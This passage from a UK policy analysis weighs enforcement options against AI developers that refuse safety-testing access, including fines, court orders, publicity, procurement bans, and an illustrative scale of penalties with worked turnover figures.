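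Parliament could also make individuals liable. Under the digital markets regime, the CMA can fine a named senior manager up to £30,000, plus £15,000 a day, for failing without reasonable excuse to prevent a breach of an information notice. Knowingly or recklessly giving the CMA false information can lead to two years in prison, but people outside the UK commit this offence only if they are British nationals or usually live in the UK. If the managers who control a model work in San Francisco, the person most exposed might be the head of the London office, who may have no authority to grant access.

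In the most serious online safety cases, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, as Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* calls them. The court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or order internet providers and app stores to block it. These measures would be an odd response to an AI developer already threatening to leave the UK, since they too would cut off its British customers. They would make more sense against a single model released before testing was finished, while the developer's older models stayed on sale.

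### Publicity and public contracts

Publicising a refusal costs the government almost nothing. Euro Car Parks asked the High Court to stop the CMA from naming it, which suggests that it feared the publicity, but the judge refused. A bank choosing an AI supplier might care a great deal that one developer had refused a safety test. But some customers might admire a company for resisting the government, as many did with Apple, so the announcement should state exactly what the public body asked for. For example, "refused ten days of API access" would embarrass a developer more than "failed to comply with a notice".

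The government can also stop buying from a developer. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies can exclude suppliers on certain grounds, including professional misconduct and threats to national security, and ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list. Refusing an access notice is not one of the listed grounds, though Parliament could add it. Ministers have considered a similar measure for essential services. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August 2026 that possible changes to the cyber bill included a ban on buying from risky vendors.

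The money lost would often be small. If the developer with £1 billion of UK sales earned £50 million of that from public contracts, losing them would cost it 0.25% of its worldwide turnover. A ban would also leave government departments without a model they might need for cyber defence. It would have to cover resellers, because many organisations buy AI models through a cloud company. A ban would be most useful for new contracts, where officials could require cooperation with AISI before signing.

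### An illustrative scale of penalties

An AI statute could combine several of these remedies. This wording is an illustration and does not come from any bill or proposal:

1. If a developer fails to comply with an access notice without a reasonable excuse, the public body may fine it up to 5% of its group's daily worldwide turnover for each day after the deadline.
2. If the failure lasts more than ten working days, the public body may also impose a fixed fine of up to £20 million or 1% of the group's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
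3. If the developer releases the model before the testing window ends, the maximum fixed fine is £20 million or 10% of that turnover, whichever is higher.
4. The public body may ask the High Court to order compliance, and the court must hear the application within five working days.
5. Withdrawing from the UK does not cancel a fine for an earlier failure, but daily fines stop when the developer no longer does business in the UK or offers any model there.

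For the developer with a turnover of £20 billion, daily fines could total about £38 million in the first two weeks, before the fixed fine became available. A foreign export ban could count as a reasonable excuse under paragraph 1.

Paragraph 3 allows a fine of £2 billion, which would be disproportionate if the developer had launched one day early when testing was nearly complete. But a 1% limit might be too low to deter a deliberate early launch. If releasing the model four weeks sooner were worth £300 million worldwide, and the developer thought it had a 50% chance of having to pay a fine, the fine would need to exceed £600 million to make waiting cheaper.

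Paragraph 5 caps the cost of leaving, and critics could say this rewards a developer for doing so. But daily fines that continued after the developer had closed its office and lost its last British customer would probably never be paid, and the growing debt would discourage it from coming back.
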